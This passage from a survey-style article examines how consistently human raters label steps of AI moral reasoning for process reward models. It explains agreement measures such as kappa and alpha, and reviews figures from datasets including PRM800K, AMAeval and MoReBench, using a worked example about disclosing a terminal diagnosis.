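# Disagreement among human raters who label steps of moral reasoning

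## What raters are asked to judge and how agreement is measured

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning before they answer. On a moral question, this reasoning is a short argument that states some facts, explains what matters about them, and ends with advice. Developers can ask people to mark each step as sound or unsound. A second model learns from these marks to score the steps of arguments that nobody has read. Developers then use the scores to train the first model or to pick the best of several answers it has written.

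The second model is a process reward model. A reward model scores another model's output. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) contrasts process reward models with outcome reward models, which estimate whether an answer will turn out correct. He sums up the question for a process reward model as "Are the reasoning steps sound?" In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) formally define it as a model that takes in the problem and all the steps so far and returns a probability that the latest step is correct. Because the score depends on the problem and the earlier steps, the same sentence can score well in one argument and badly in another.

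A moral reasoning step is one separable move in an argument about what to do, such as stating a fact or weighing two duties. Human raters judge each step and give it a step label, usually sound, neutral or unsound. The process reward model learns what to reward from these labels, so it matters whether two raters would give the same ones.

### Where step labels come from

The practice of labeling reasoning steps comes from mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues released PRM800K, the dataset that set the pattern for later work. It holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A version of GPT-4 generated the solutions, and raters marked each step positive, negative or neutral. A reward model trained on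 the labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems in a test set, clearly more than a model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how far the result would apply beyond mathematics.

Even in mathematics, the middle label, "neutral", was described in two different ways. In the paper's main text, it signals ambiguity, for example when a step is subtly misleading or is a poor idea that is technically valid. In the labelling instructions summarised in an appendix, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but, unlike a positive step, does not move towards the solution.

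Lightman and colleagues also gave raters the correct final answer to each problem, which moral questions lack. They wrote their own key for a set of test questions, and every candidate labelled 30 of these before the main phase. Only those who matched the key at least 75% of the time were accepted. The team then slipped more test questions into the work and removed raters whose quality fell too far. This method treats any departure from the key as an error, which is reasonable for algebra. Moral arguments have no existing key, so someone has to write one, and the raters who pass a test against it may be those who happen to share the writer's views.

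Human labels are expensive, and researchers working on mathematics have since looked for alternatives. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common method in which a model takes the reasoning up to a given step and completes it many times. The step's label is the share of completions that reach the known answer. These labels can still be worse than human ones, but the larger problem for moral reasoning is that the method requires a known answer. Somebody would have to settle the verdict first, and a step would then be rated by how often it led to that verdict, even if it gave a bad reason. Gadetsky and colleagues use neither human labels nor known answers. They train on a language model's own estimates of where the first error lies, which for moral steps would presumably replace the raters' standards with the language model's existing ones.

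### Six steps about a diagnosis

A family asks a doctor not to tell a patient that her cancer is terminal. A model that receives this case might reason as follows (the words in brackets name the kind of step):

1. The family has asked for silence. (stating a fact)
2. Silence would stop the patient planning her last months. (naming a consideration)
3. Respect for persons requires telling competent patients, unless they have said they do not want to know. (deriving a rule)
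4. The family's request does not express such a wish of hers. (applying the rule)
5. The duty to tell outweighs sparing her distress. (weighing)
6. So the doctor should ask her what she wants to know, and tell her. (concluding)

A "sound" step could be one that is factually true, relevant, validly inferred, or morally acceptable. A full definition covers all four by requiring that the step follow from what precedes it and that its premises, including moral ones, be acceptable. For a step that states a new fact, "what precedes it" has to include the description of the case. Raters often check only the inference or only the premises, and how much that matters varies from step to step.

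Raters can quickly check step 1, that the family has asked for silence, against the case. It is true, though a rater could still call it irrelevant if she thinks a family's wishes have no bearing on what a doctor owes a patient. Step 2 combines a prediction with a value judgment. A rater could doubt that silence would stop the patient from planning, since the patient may have guessed the prognosis already and some people put their affairs in order without hearing one. A rater who accepts the prediction must still judge whether the loss of that planning counts against silence, though few would deny that it does.

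The rule in step 3 is harder to judge. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) argues that moving from a value to a rule is abduction rather than deduction. The reasoner supposes that someone honours the value in this situation, then looks for a rule that, if followed, would honour it. More than one rule can fit. A doctor might show respect for persons by telling the patient, or by first finding out how she makes decisions and whom she wants in the room. A rater may therefore like the rule but find the derivation weak. Another may accept the derivation but reject the rule because she thinks respect for the individual should not be the guiding value when a family is involved.

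Step 4 is mostly plain logic, but a rater who believes that families normally speak for their sick members may think that the request does express the patient's wish. The step also shows at most that the family's request is not a refusal by the patient. She may have refused separately, for example by telling a nurse last year that she never wanted to hear such news. In addition, the rule covers competent patients, but no step states that this patient is competent. A rater who notices this omission has no obvious place to mark it, because step labels attach to what the model wrote.

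For the weighing in step 5, "sound" can hardly mean anything except morally acceptable. If a rater thinks that sparing a dying woman distress matters more, rereading the case will not show her that she is wrong. She can then mark the conclusion in step 6 sound, because it follows from the steps before it, or unsound, because it rests on a weighing she rejects. Two careful raters with identical moral views could label step 6 differently because each applied a different half of the definition.

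Where a rater puts PRM800K's neutral label depends on how it is defined. A hesitant rater will put it on the weighing if it means doubtful, but on the statement that the family has asked for silence if it means correct without advancing the reasoning. In the main phase of PRM800K, raters stopped at the first negative step. Gadetsky and colleagues likewise use only the position of the first error, because what counts as correct can become ambiguous after it. Under that convention, a rater who rejects the rule in step 3 never marks steps 4 to 6. If a second rater marks all six, a researcher can compare the two only on the first three, which leaves out the weighing, where many raters might have disagreed.

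### How instructions narrow the question

Written instructions can reduce this freedom, but listing several requirements under a single label does not. *VersaPRM* (2025), a process reward model for several subjects beyond mathematics, defines a GOOD step as one that is correct, verifiable, appropriate to the steps before it, and insightful. A step is "verifiable" if it can be checked with common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference, and a step that takes extensive effort to verify is labeled BAD. The definition was not written for ethics. Applied literally, it would make step 5 BAD, along with every other step that weighs competing considerations, because no quick reference settles whether a duty to tell outweighs a person's distress. A rater who notices this will probably rely on her own sense of what the label is for.

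Galatolo and colleagues asked raters a different question about each kind of reasoning step. For AMAeval, their benchmark of how well language models reason about moral cases, they had GPT-4o models write dilemmas along with two kinds of step: deriving a rule from a value, and applying that rule to an action and its consequences. Raters from a pool of eight people at graduate level or above scored each derivation from 1 (unconvincing) to 4 (convincing), or marked the value as irrelevant to the case. They marked each application as correct or incorrect, so a rater can accept an application without endorsing the rule behind it.

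The team trained a classifier on these labels to score new reasoning, which is close to a process reward model for moral argument. The version they chose matched the raters' labels on 75% of test items for applications. It did equally well on derivations when the team reduced the scale to convincing or not, but matched only 26% on the full scale. The scheme is cleaner than a single label of "sound", partly because it leaves out weighing one rule against another. It compares each consequence with each rule separately and has no counterpart to step 5 of the diagnosis case.

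In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason in four fixed steps: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the case from several perspectives, and reach a judgment. Three raters judged which ethical theories a step drew on and whether a shift from one theory to another was justified. These are step-level judgments about morality, but a rater can classify step 3 of the diagnosis case as Kantian without deciding whether it is sound. In a pilot in the same study, a language model scored the soundness of steps.

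The main alternative to labelling steps is the rubric. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts read each moral case and listed criteria for good reasoning about it, each weighted by importance. A criterion is a yes-or-no test of one feature that the reasoning should have or avoid. One for the diagnosis case might be "notes that nobody has asked the patient what she wants to know". Each rubric has at least 20 criteria, and the 1,000 cases have 23,018 in total. Checking a criterion is much easier than judging a step that weighs considerations against each other, and two raters will probably agree. But this only moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, when an expert decides which criteria to include and how much each should count. A second expert reviews each rubric and can change it, which adds another opinion.

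In one part of *MoReBench*, the experts are asked to reason solely within a named moral theory. Their rubrics are the counterpart of framework-relative labels, which mark a step as sound given a particular theory and leave open whether the theory is right.

### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure of how far two raters agree is raw agreement, the share of steps to which they give the same label:

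raw agreement = steps with the same label / all steps that both raters labelled

If two raters give the same label to 88 of 100 steps, raw agreement is 0.88. This figure is easy to understand, but people can overrate it because raters often agree by chance. Two raters who labeled 90% of steps "sound" at random, without reading them, would agree on about 82% of the steps.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce, and divides it by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

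kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two raters agree on 88 of 100 steps, and each calls 90 of the steps sound. If they assigned labels at random at that rate, they would both say "sound" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the steps and both say "unsound" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each rater calls only 50 of the steps sound, chance agreement falls to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and the same 88 matches give a kappa of (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.76.

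| | Each rater calls 90 of 100 steps sound | Each rater calls 50 of 100 steps sound |
|---|---|---|
| Both say sound | 84 | 44 |
| Both say unsound | 4 | 44 |
| They differ | 12 | 12 |
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Both pairs of raters differ on 12 steps, but the first pair comes out much worse, and it does agree less often on which steps are unsound. In the lopsided case, at least one rater labelled 16 steps "unsound", and the raters agree on 4 of them, compared with 44 of 56 in the balanced case. Someone who wants a model to recognise bad steps has good reason to care about this difference, which raw agreement doesn't show.

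Lopsided labels are normal in real data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps were correct, even though the team had selected for solutions with wrong final answers. If two raters each called 73.1% of steps sound and agreed on 88 of every 100 steps, their kappa would be 0.69.

Kappa in Cohen's form compares two raters. (Fleiss' kappa is a related measure for larger groups.) Krippendorff's alpha is more general. As He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, explain, it works with any number of raters, with gaps where a rater skipped an item, and with different kinds of scale. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form in terms of disagreement:

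alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between labels on the same step. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from all the labels, regardless of step. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they do no better than chance, and negative when they disagree systematically. In the lopsided example, observed disagreement is 0.12 and expected disagreement is about 0.18, so alpha is 0.34, nearly the same as kappa.

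With three labels, the researcher has to decide how far apart they are. If every pair of different labels is equally far apart, "sound" against "neutral" counts as much disagreement as "sound" against "unsound". If the researcher scores "unsound", "neutral" and "sound" as −1, 0 and +1 and squares the differences, as is usual for a numerical scale, "sound" against "unsound" counts four times as much as "sound" against "neutral". This scoring seems sensible if "neutral" is a halfway point, but less so when some raters use it to mean "correct but idle".

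The thresholds for an acceptable alpha are conventions, usually taken from Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis*. It advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. By this standard, AMAeval's labels support only tentative conclusions, with an alpha of 0.68 for derivations and 0.70 for applications. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a dataset of hateful posts with labels for moral categories such as harm and loyalty, calls a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", so a value of 0.65 can count as substantial agreement in one paper and fall below the minimum in another. Krippendorff complained in *Reliability in Content Analysis* that misconceptions about how such measures behave were widespread even in his own field, where researchers routinely check agreement.

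A single figure for a whole dataset can also mislead, because agreement can vary with the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a process reward model for answering questions using a search engine, reports agreement on its automatic step labels separately for each kind of step. In what appears to be a comparison with a stronger model's labels, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the judge had to decide whether a passage added useful new information. None of these steps had moral content, but easy steps could raise the average in the same way in a moral argument. If two raters agreed on five steps of the diagnosis case and always disagreed on the sixth, the weighing, their raw agreement would be 83%.

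None of these measures shows why raters differ. He and colleagues note that low agreement can come from an ambiguous task, several valid interpretations, or inconsistent raters. For moral steps, the most important distinction is between rater error and principled disagreement. Rater error is disagreement caused by misreading, fatigue or a slip, which the rater would correct on reflection. Principled disagreement remains when all raters are careful, because they hold different moral standards.

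Discussion among raters can help separate error from real disagreement. The *MFTCXplain* team held one round of discussion after labelling, which cleared up some misunderstandings of the task, and agreement rose. At least part of the earlier disagreement was therefore probably error, although a rater can also give way in a discussion without changing her mind. Another method is to ask raters for their reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) collected each verdict and the moral grounds for it, and treated the majority's label as a practical point of comparison rather than as the moral truth. In the diagnosis case, a rater who overlooked the words "unless they have said they do not want to know" might mark step 3 unsound, and so might a rater who believes that the family should hear such news first. Both would give the same label, but only the first would withdraw it after noticing the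 words she had missed.

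## Agreement figures from studies of AI moral reasoning

How much raters agree depends a good deal on what they are judging. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave three people the same 100 everyday dilemmas and asked several questions about each one. The three nearly always agreed on which option was better for the person described in the dilemma (kappa 0.92), but agreed much less on which option to choose (kappa 0.32). Three studies that asked people about the reasoning itself report figures between these two, although some of those figures measure something narrower than they seem to.

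### Who benefits, and what to do

Shafiei and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models still treat people fairly when the models have to work out someone's race and gender from a logic puzzle instead of reading them from a label. To test this, they had three raters mark which option in each dilemma favoured the person concerned. The same raters also answered questions that bear more directly on moral judgment.

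In one of the dilemmas, a teacher sees a colleague, who is a close friend, bullying students and can either stay silent or report it. Raters marked whether the text describes the friend in good, bad or neutral terms, and which option is better for the friend, ethics aside (in this case, silence). They also chose between the two options themselves, first from the dilemma alone and again after reading a short account of the consequences. In that account, reporting the colleague ends the friendship, and staying silent lets the bullying get worse until a parent reports it and the teacher loses the job.

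| Question | Raw agreement between pairs of raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described? | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Does the text describe the person as good, bad or neutral? | 0.83 to 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Which option to choose, before reading the consequences? | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Which option to choose, after reading them? | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.36 |

The same people answered every question about the same dilemmas, so differences between raters or cases can't explain the gap. Uneven label frequencies can't explain it either, because chance agreement, calculated from raw agreement and kappa, is close to 0.5 for all four questions. Pairs of raters agreed on about two-thirds of the choices, compared with the half expected if all three raters had tossed coins.

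The pairwise figures also show that the three raters split two to one on 6 dilemmas when asked who benefits, on 51 when first asked what to do, and on 48 after reading the consequences. Shafiei and colleagues settled every question by majority vote, so on about half of the dilemmas the recorded decision differs from one rater's answer.

Kappa rose by only 0.04 after the raters saw the consequences, which is probably too little to distinguish from no change with 100 dilemmas. If the raters had disagreed mainly because each imagined a different outcome, giving them all the same outcome should have increased agreement more. Shafiei and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the moral ambiguity of the dilemmas, which seems likely. But each rater filled in both answers on the same row of a spreadsheet, and some may have stuck with their first choice.

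The raters judged cases without seeing any reasoning. In the diagnosis case, the question of who benefits resembles step 2, which covers what the patient would lose from silence, and the question of what to do resembles the conclusion. The study has no counterpart to the steps in between, the derivation and application of a rule.

### Whether the inference works

Galatolo and colleagues come closest to asking about inference alone. Their alphas are 0.68 for deriving a rule from a value and 0.70 for applying the rule, each based on about 200 items.

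In one example from the dataset, Clara discovers that her father has been running a financial scam on elderly people and has to decide whether to confront him. One argument starts from fairness and ends with a rule about holding people accountable when they exploit others. It received a 4, the top score. Another starts from loyalty and ends with the rule that loyalty should not come at the expense of justice. Many people would accept that rule, but the argument received a 1, presumably because the rule limits loyalty instead of following from it. Raters can evidently accept a step's conclusion and still give the step a low score, which is necessary if the label is to measure whether the conclusion follows.

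For the applications, the team gave GPT-4o models a rule, an action and its consequences, and had them generate one argument that the action satisfies the rule and another that it violates the rule. This produced wrong arguments that sound plausible. The team told raters that at least one argument in each pair should logically be wrong, but that a vague rule might occasionally make both look right. Raters could then mark both correct, but were told to avoid this when possible.

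Raters marked both arguments as correct in at least 16 of the 545 pairs, since they accepted 305 arguments that the rule was satisfied and 256 that it was violated, a total of 561. In these pairs, the rule was presumably too loose to determine whether the act satisfied it. "Uphold the sanctity of life" might be such a rule, since two people can apply it to the same act and reach opposite results without either making a mistake in logic.

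The pairing also affects how to interpret the alpha of 0.70. Once a rater has decided which side of a pair is right, the instructions largely determine her second label. If the raters who supplied the agreement figure saw whole pairs, 200 labels would contain little more than 100 separate decisions. The first few items in the sheet also came with labels and explanations. This is good practice, but it teaches raters the team's way of reading such arguments, and their later agreement is partly a result of that training.

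Raters judged 56% of the usable applications correct. If the applications that two raters labeled had a similar mix, an alpha of 0.70 means that the two raters disagreed on about 15% of them.

The figure for derivations is harder to translate into a rate of agreement, because it depends on how differences between scores are weighted, which Galatolo and colleagues don't specify. If every difference counts equally, an alpha of 0.68 would mean that two raters gave the same score about three-quarters of the time, given the mix of scores in the final dataset. If larger differences count for more, as they do on a numerical scale, the same alpha could arise even if the raters gave identical scores only 40% of the time, provided they were never more than a point apart.

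This may be why the classifier the team trained on the labels did so badly on the full scale. The team tried seven model sizes, from half a billion to 72 billion parameters. None matched the raters on more than 35% of derivations with five possible answers (the scores from 1 to 4, or "irrelevant value"). Always answering "4" would have matched 35.5% of the dataset. When the team reduced the scale to convincing or not, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% on derivations, depending on model size, and was between 62.5% and 77.5% on applications.

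Even 75% is not much better than a simple baseline for derivations. Raters gave 117 of the 200 derivations a score of 3 or 4, so a program that always answered "convincing" would be right 59% of the time, or 71% if the items where the value was irrelevant are excluded. The classifiers may have failed on the full scale because they had too few examples, because the labels were noisy, or both, and the results don't show which. Still, the results give anyone planning to train a process reward model a reason to prefer coarse labels to fine ones until someone has shown that raters can use the fine ones consistently.

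### Whether a change of moral theory makes sense

A model reasoning about a moral question often shifts from one ethical theory to another. Asked whether someone was wrong to swear at a boyfriend during a game of Monopoly, one model considered the speaker's intentions and then the boyfriend's hurt feelings. A second model classed these steps as virtue ethics and utilitarianism, respectively. Huang and colleagues asked three graduate research assistants with some background in moral philosophy or ethics whether shifts like this were logically justified. The assistants said yes in 85 of 90 judgments (94.4%).

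The 94.4% figure is the rate at which the three assistants approved transitions, not the rate at which they agreed with each other. Each assistant judged 30 transitions, 20 of which all three saw, and five of the 90 verdicts were rejections. Huang and colleagues report no kappa or alpha for these verdicts, and neither can be calculated from the percentage alone, because it is compatible with very different levels of agreement. If the five rejections fell on five different shared transitions, with one assistant dissenting each time, alpha would be −0.07, slightly worse than chance. If three of them fell on one shared transition and the other two on transitions that only one assistant saw, alpha would be 1.

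In the same study, the assistants disagreed much more sharply with the scoring model, GPT-OSS-120B. This model labeled every transition in about 3,600 chains of reasoning as justified or not and gave its confidence in each label. The team averaged the results into a score that is 1 when every transition is justified with full confidence and 0 when none is. The average score ranged from 0.185 to 0.191, depending on which model had written the reasoning.

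Most of that small score comes from the convention that chains that never change theory automatically receive a 1. These chains make up between 16.4% and 17.8% of the total. If the team applied the formula as printed, the remaining chains averaged between 0.01 and 0.03. The scoring model therefore rejected nearly all the changes of theory (or accepted them with very low confidence), while the assistants accepted nearly all of those they saw. Huang and colleagues present the human result as support for the transitions that their method detects, but it hardly supports the scores that the model gave those transitions.

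In another task, the assistants rated whole chains of reasoning for coherence, from 0 to 100. Under the form's instructions, a chain that never changed theory should get 85 to 100, a chain with one change 65 to 85, with two changes 45 to 65, and with three or more 20 to 50. Only 23 of the 90 ratings fell in the prescribed band, and none did for the chains that changed theory most. Chains with a single theory and chains that switched constantly both averaged 81.2. The assistants gave a score of exactly 80 in 35 of the 90 cases.

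This study has a chance-corrected figure, an intraclass correlation of 0.395. The intraclass correlation is related to alpha and is used for numerical ratings. The version the team used ignores consistent differences in how harshly raters score. A value of 0.395 is low, but when nearly all ratings are close to 80, the lack of variation lowers the correlation, much as kappa is lower when most labels are "sound".

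The assistants may have overlooked the changes of theory, or they may have thought that such changes do no harm. Their verdicts on single transitions suggest the second, since someone who finds nearly every move between theories justified has little reason to take off 40 points for three of them. If so, they were disagreeing on principle with the form's standard of coherence. But the form was also poor, because it never labelled the theory behind each step and the assistants had to infer the changes from the prose. In the corrected version of their paper, Huang and colleagues describe this and other defects, including a mismatch in their records for 19 of the 90 items, and decline to choose between the explanations.

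The assistants also divided 100 points among five theories for each step, according to how much the step drew on each. The average cosine similarity between their points and the scoring model's was 0.859. (Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions, with 1 for identical ones.) Similarity can be high even for a careless rater when the model spreads its points fairly evenly. If the model divided its points 35, 20, 20, 15 and 10, a rater who gave every theory 20 points without reading the step would get a similarity of 0.92. We therefore can't tell whether 0.859 is a good result for careful raters without knowing what careless raters would get.

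### Whether an answer meets an expert's criterion

Rubrics avoid some of these problems by asking for much smaller judgments. To check how reliably people can make them, the *MoReBench* team had three language models each answer the same 100 of its cases. Two human experts independently marked whether each answer met each criterion in the rubric. Across 7,176 judgments, kappa was 0.75, which the team calls excellent. If the experts marked about half of the criteria as met, they would have differed on roughly one in eight.

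This is agreement about what an answer contains. Suppose a rubric for the diagnosis case includes the criterion "gives weight to the family's view of what she can bear". One expert thinks any decent answer must do this, and another thinks the family's view is irrelevant. Both will mark the criterion as met for an answer that discusses the family's view at length, because they are judging only whether the discussion is there. They could reach a kappa of 1 on the whole rubric even if they disagreed about the importance of every criterion in it.

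The 0.75 figure also pools very different kinds of criteria. The largest group (38.6%) concerns whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations. Another 24.2% concern how it brings those considerations together, which is closer to the weighing step in the diagnosis case. Spotting a mention of a stakeholder is presumably easier than deciding whether an answer justifies a trade-off, so 0.75 may overstate agreement on the second kind.

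The team recruited 53 experts to decide what should be in the rubrics. Of these, 64% had a doctorate (a PhD or a law degree), and the rest had a bachelor's or master's degree and relevant professional experience. About three-quarters were men. Twenty-nine were from the United States, 9 from the United Kingdom, 6 from Canada, 2 each from India and Australia, and 1 each from Spain, Finland, Mexico, Korea and New Zealand (counts converted from percentages). So 44 of the 53 came from three countries, and the criteria largely reflect what people trained in English-speaking philosophy departments look for.

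The experts also gave each criterion a weight, from −3 for something critically detrimental to +3 for something critically important. Nearly four-fifths of the criteria got +2 or +3. Each weight is itself a moral judgment. An expert who decides that an answer loses three points for ignoring the patient's wishes and one for ignoring the family's has taken a position on the diagnosis case before any model has answered it.

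After the second expert's review, the research team also checked each rubric. According to the team, the review reduces the influence of individual perspectives and captures a range of views about good moral reasoning. It surely catches some mistakes and omissions, but the reviewer starts from a finished list, and people who edit a list tend to leave most of it alone. The process also produces only one rubric per case, so it does not show whether experts agree on the criteria. Measuring that would require comparing rubrics that two experts wrote independently for the same case.

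*MoReBench* reports one experiment that bears indirectly on rater disagreement. Six experts wrote arguments of about 500 words on 30 cases, deliberately producing a poor, a middling and a good one for each, with the conclusion assigned at random. Five other experts wrote good arguments for the opposite conclusions. A language model graded all the arguments against the rubrics. The first group's good arguments averaged 0.53 and the second group's averaged 0.55, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56).

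The team concludes that the rubrics don't favour either conclusion, and on average that seems right. The averages are weaker evidence about any particular rubric, because they would still match if half the rubrics leaned one way and half the other.

The scores themselves are perhaps more interesting than the difference between them. By the team's description, an argument earns the maximum score by meeting every desirable criterion and no undesirable one. If 0.53 is on a scale from 0 to 1, experts who were trying to reason well earned only about half of the available credit under rubrics written by their peers. Length must explain some of the shortfall, since nobody can adequately address twenty or more criteria in 500 words. The rest may reflect real disagreement about what an argument should mention, but the experiment can't show how much.

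*MoReBench-Theory*, the part of MoReBench in which experts reason within a single named theory, has 150 cases covering five theories: Kant's ethics of duty, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, and Scanlon's and Gauthier's versions of the social contract. Experts should disagree less when the theory is fixed, though philosophers do argue over what Kant's theory implies in a given case. The published results cover models, which averaged 65.9% on the Kantian rubrics and 56.7% on Gauthier's, and don't compare two experts working within the same theory. Each theory also appears to have its own 30 cases, so the set can't be used to compare how a Kantian and a utilitarian would grade the same argument.

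### Whether the criteria are the right ones

The instructions for writing the rubrics required each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include, and not to depend on one particular line of argument. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) checked all 11,450 criteria in the 500 public cases against this rule and rewrote 5,043 of them (44.0%). When they graded 13 models again with the new wording, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained at least 16.8 points.

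In one case, a person is hesitating over medication that a therapist has recommended. An expert had required a good answer to explain that refusing would leave the therapist without a clear way forward. The new version requires the answer to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options and future care. Most sensible answers will meet that requirement, but far fewer would mention the therapist's predicament, and it isn't obvious that they should.

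The original criterion may well be one expert's personal preoccupation, as Zhu and Lazar suggest, but it may also be a good observation that most people miss. *MoReBench* asked for both general criteria and criteria specific to the context of each dilemma, and these two demands conflict. The rewriting favours generality. This probably makes the criteria easier to agree on, because it leaves out the part people might have disagreed about. For example, people who disagree about what respect requires can still agree that respect matters.

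GPT-5.4 decided which criteria broke the rule and proposed new ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced the proposals. Zhu and Lazar chose GPT-5.4 because it was the strictest of three models they had compared on a sample of 100 cases. It passed 52.1% of the criteria written by humans, compared with 56.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70.1% for Kimi K2.5. All three passed a larger share of the criteria written by models.

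The three judges unanimously failed 23.8% of the human criteria, unanimously passed 42.8%, and split on the remaining third. The 44% figure therefore depends heavily on which model does the judging. A more cautious finding would be that all three judged about a quarter of the criteria too narrow. The experts who wrote the criteria might not agree, since models may share a bias toward the broad, balanced phrasing they tend to produce.

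There is also some doubt about what the higher scores mean. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, passed 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria that describe desirable features, while the far larger Claude Sonnet 4 passed 3,956. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can organise moral considerations well when the rubric is fair. The scores could equally mean that the criteria are now so easy that they no longer separate good reasoning from mediocre. A test with human graders could help decide between these explanations, for example by checking whether the rewritten rubrics still separate the poor, middling and good arguments that experts wrote for *MoReBench*.

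Another of Zhu and Lazar's results matters more for anyone who labels steps. They had models write rubrics for the same cases and found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point. They then graded the same answer against both. In 887 pairs (17%), the answer met only one criterion, and in nearly three quarters of those it failed the human one. In a case about taking a German shepherd to college, for example, the answer failed an expert's criterion, which required it to "honestly" assess whether a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for the dog. It met the model's criterion, which required it to consider the dog's welfare and whether campus life would suit it.

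The grader here was also a model, and human graders might be less sensitive to such differences. But if rewording a question can change the verdict this often while barely changing the question's meaning, a team that asks raters whether a step is "sound" should not expect the same labels as a team that asks whether it is "convincing".

A model judged whether the points in the human rubrics also appeared in rubrics by three leading models, and found between 84% and 89% of them. When Zhu and Lazar instead compared the texts by a numerical measure of similarity, across more cases and more models, 46.5% of the human points had no close counterpart. They warn that the numerical measure is a poor guide to moral content. Still, the gap is a reminder that a claim such as "these two experts agree on 85% of the considerations" depends on how one decides whether two considerations are the same.

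Some of the differences are substantive. In a case about a music journalist asked to celebrate a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct, the human expert wanted answers to note that the other members may be blameless and that someone else will probably write the article if this journalist refuses. GPT-5.4's rubric had neither point, but it had one about whether the journalist's lifelong love of the band creates a conflict of interest. All of these points are reasonable to look for, and a model trained on one list would learn to raise different points from a model trained on the other.

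### Does agreement fall from content to verdict?

Arranged by the type of question, the human figures look like this:

| What raters judged | Study | Raters and items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which option benefits the person | Shafiei and colleagues | 3 raters, 100 dilemmas | kappa 0.92 |
| Whether an answer meets a criterion | *MoReBench* | 2 experts, 7,176 judgments | kappa 0.75 |
| How the text describes the person | Shafiei and colleagues | 3 raters, 100 dilemmas | kappa 0.71 |
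| Whether an argument applies a rule correctly | Galatolo and colleagues | pool of 8, about 200 items | alpha 0.70 |
| Whether a rule follows from a value | Galatolo and colleagues | pool of 8, about 200 items | alpha 0.68 |
| Whether a change of theory is justified | Huang and colleagues | 3 raters, 90 judgments | none reported |
| How coherent the whole chain is | Huang and colleagues | 3 raters, 90 ratings | intraclass correlation 0.395 |
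| Which option to choose | Shafiei and colleagues | 3 raters, 100 dilemmas | kappa 0.32 and 0.36 |

Raters agreed much more on content than on moral verdicts, and this difference is solid because the same raters judged both on the same dilemmas. It is less clear that they agreed more on content than on inference, since four figures covering both kinds of question lie between 0.68 and 0.75. For example, raters agreed on whether a text describes someone favourably, which is a question of content, about as well as other raters agreed on whether an argument applied a rule correctly.

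The figures fit somewhat better if the questions are sorted by whether raters had to rely on their own view of the right action. In every case with a figure of 0.68 or more, they could leave that view out. They took the rule from the argument or the criterion from an expert, or they were told to ignore ethics and consider only one person's interests. Agreement was much lower when they had to choose the action themselves. The coherence ratings fit less neatly, because agreement was low even though the form supplied a standard, but the assistants didn't apply that standard.

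Comparing coefficients across studies can't establish either reading, mainly because the items differ so much in difficulty. Changing the mix of easy and hard items can produce almost any coefficient for almost any type of question. Half of the applications in the two-sided dataset argue for a side that is usually wrong, and some of those must be easy to reject, while the 100 dilemmas come from a collection of hard choices. Shafiei and colleagues' raters would have agreed on the verdict if they had been asked whether a doctor may steal from an unconscious patient, and Galatolo and colleagues would probably have found lower alphas if they had used only subtle mistakes.

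The raters also differ between studies. Graduate students who have learned to separate an argument's validity from the truth of its premises may agree on inferences more than other raters would. The intraclass correlation, which applies to ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, is also not interchangeable with a kappa for a choice between two options.

Two of the figures are a little easier to compare because both come from a choice between two labels that raters used about equally often. Pairs of raters disagreed on about 15% of the applications of a rule (if the estimate above is right) and on about a third of the choices of what to do. That gap is large, but it may reflect differences in the items and the raters as well as in the question.

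A better test would ask the same raters all the questions about the same argument. For the diagnosis case, they would say whether silence would stop the patient from planning, whether the rule about telling competent patients follows from respect for persons, and whether the duty to tell outweighs sparing her distress. Each rater would then serve as their own control, as in the study of the 100 dilemmas. The test would also measure agreement on weighing, the step where disagreement seems most likely and which the AMAeval raters did not judge. The closest existing figures are the 0.32 to 0.36 for choosing an action. Raters who read an argument before judging its weighing might agree more than that, either because the argument persuades them or because they check only whether the weighing fits the steps before it.

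## Scoring moral reasoning in psychology, medicine and engineering

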